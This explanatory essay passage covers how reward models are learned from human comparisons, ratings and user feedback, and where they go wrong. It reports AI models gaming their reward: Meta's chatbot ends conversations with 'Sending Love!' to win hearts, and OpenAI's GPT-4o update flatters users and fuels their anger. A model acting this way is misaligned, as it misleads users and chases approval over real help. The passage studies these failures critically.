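Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's list.

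So people also favoured their own side in their considered answers, which means this preference can't be purely an impulse that the algorithm exploits. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, readers saw much less hostility without seeing more tweets from their own side. That fix works by adding a goal that the users hadn't stated.

The analysis was exploratory and had very few tweets to choose from, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could draw on far more tweets, including civil ones from political opponents, which readers might welcome. Nobody used the new feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been happier with it. What people say they want can also be unreliable, for the reasons already given.

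### From ratings to a reward model

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains how developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score r. The scores have to fit a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

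This is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with β set to 1.

The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a number instead of text. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored that answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below, so training changes the model most on comparisons it gets badly wrong. When 90% of raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

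Only the gap between scores matters, so a choice between two terrible answers looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones. A high score therefore means only that an answer would probably be chosen over the alternatives.

The formula also assumes that each answer has one fixed strength and that raters' choices are noisy reflections of it. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert argues that the conditions for using a single score hardly ever hold. Raters' preferences drift while they work and depend on how the screen presents the answers. Each choice also mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. Paid raters may have pages of instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether they follow those or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the reward model learns what the company asked for rather than what the raters themselves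 value.

### When raters want different things

Differences between people cause a further problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college.

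Suppose 80% of the raters are richer students, who value an answer that mentions the grant at 0 and one that covers something else at 1. The other 20% value the same answers at 20 and 1. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average value, 4 compared with 1. But raters prefer the other answer in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher by log 4, or about 1.4.

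This example has two kinds of student, one of which has a very strong preference, and nobody made a mistake. The formula instead treats the split as the slips of one typical student with a moderate preference. More ratings from the same students would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when context is hidden, no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

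They also prove that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that raters compare every pair equally often. Each answer's Borda count is its average share of wins against the others. Suppose three answers have these values:

| Raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |

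Answer A has the highest average value, and most raters prefer it to either of the others. But it wins 60% of its comparisons while B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore ranks B first. If the developers had left out C, which nobody likes best, A would have won. If the majority who prefer A understood this, they could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

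Hidden context does less harm when it acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The reward model then usually still ranks the answers by their average value, even if a tired rater makes random mistakes. A rater's weakness for flattery can do more harm because it favours some answers over others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data affects people's choices, but they can't tell from it whether raters have different needs or are making different mistakes.

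### Hearts from users

Companies can also collect feedback from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta, whose chatbot lets people attach a heart to a message. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Users give one to about one message in a thousand, and the researchers counted the rest as negative examples, although someone who leaves no heart may have been satisfied.

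Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained the chatbot to score highly on this model and on separate models of helpfulness and safety. In a live test, putting a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

The chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". When training pushed too hard for hearts, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart to close a friendly conversation, so a warm goodbye can earn one without making the answer better. The reward model's accuracy on earlier chatbots did not prevent this, because those chatbots had not learned to seek hearts.

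Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly, but using retention as a check assumes that people who come back are satisfied, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives reason to doubt that.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI had a more public failure on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and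 began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this change and others, including changes to the model's memory of users, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and its account doesn't describe a test with only that signal removed.

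OpenAI made the same mistake in testing the model before release as it had in training it. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. It also admitted, in a passage quoted in a forum post of 29 April 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

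A thumbs-up records how an answer seems when someone reads it. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may enjoy hearing that she is brave, and she rates the answer long before she finds out whether the advice was good. Yet the users who liked OpenAI's flattering update weren't necessarily wrong about what they liked. OpenAI counted the flattery as an error because its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it, and the ratings alone could not have supported that judgement.

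### How developers correct the feedback

Developers kept learning from users after this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a program that decides which of several models should answer a question. The program learns partly from which answers people prefer and when they switch models by hand.

To counter flattery, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as an additional reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Some of this drop is to be expected, because training rewarded low scores on much the same measure. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for people on the free version and 75% less common for paying customers. OpenAI also reports in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it worked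 with more than 170 outside mental health experts on conversations with people in distress and reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%.

Lambert's lecture describes a similar mixture in 2026. Some companies show users two answers side by side, some collect up or down votes, and many pay raters. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website for comparing chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses. Developers often don't need human opinions when an answer can be checked. They can label a correct solution to a maths problem as better than an incorrect one, or use a short program to check whether an answer followed an instruction to avoid capital letters, but they can't check a poem or advice about a marriage in these ways.

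Developers also use real conversations to look for behaviour they don't want. For its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model to predict how the new one would behave. It estimated that about 0.056% of the new model's turns might break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards applied. The company calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The figure also measures only compliance with a policy, so users could still get answers they later regret even if it is very low.

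Lambert notes that companies rarely publish their data or their instructions to raters, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finished model reflects what the raters were told to reward.

### Users who change

All of these methods treat the user's preferences as formed before the system began to observe them. But a feed or chatbot that someone uses every day may also change what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this effect out of their model, and point to economists' models of addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from the next dose and how she feels without it.

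Earlier rankings complicate the Twitter audit because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the chronological tweets partly reflect years of past rankings. Writers may also have learned to post whatever the ranking rewards, which would change both the ranked and the chronological tweets. Comparing the two could therefore understate the ranking's influence. On the other hand, Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andrew Guess and others that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for some users. It found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months, although such an experiment can't detect changes in what everybody else posts.

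Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Suppose a man prefers frank criticism of his writing in January, but after six months with a flattering chatbot he rates frank answers lower. A reward model trained on his July ratings will predict his current ratings better than one trained on his January ratings. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's advertised drink, we can't tell from his ratings whether he now wants encouragement or the flattery has overridden what he wanted all along. Unlike in the drink example, the program that infers his preference may also have produced it.

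A company could find out whether using a chatbot changes people's preferences by randomly assigning them a frank or a flattering one for several months. If their preferences did change, the company would still have to decide whether to serve the earlier or the later ones.
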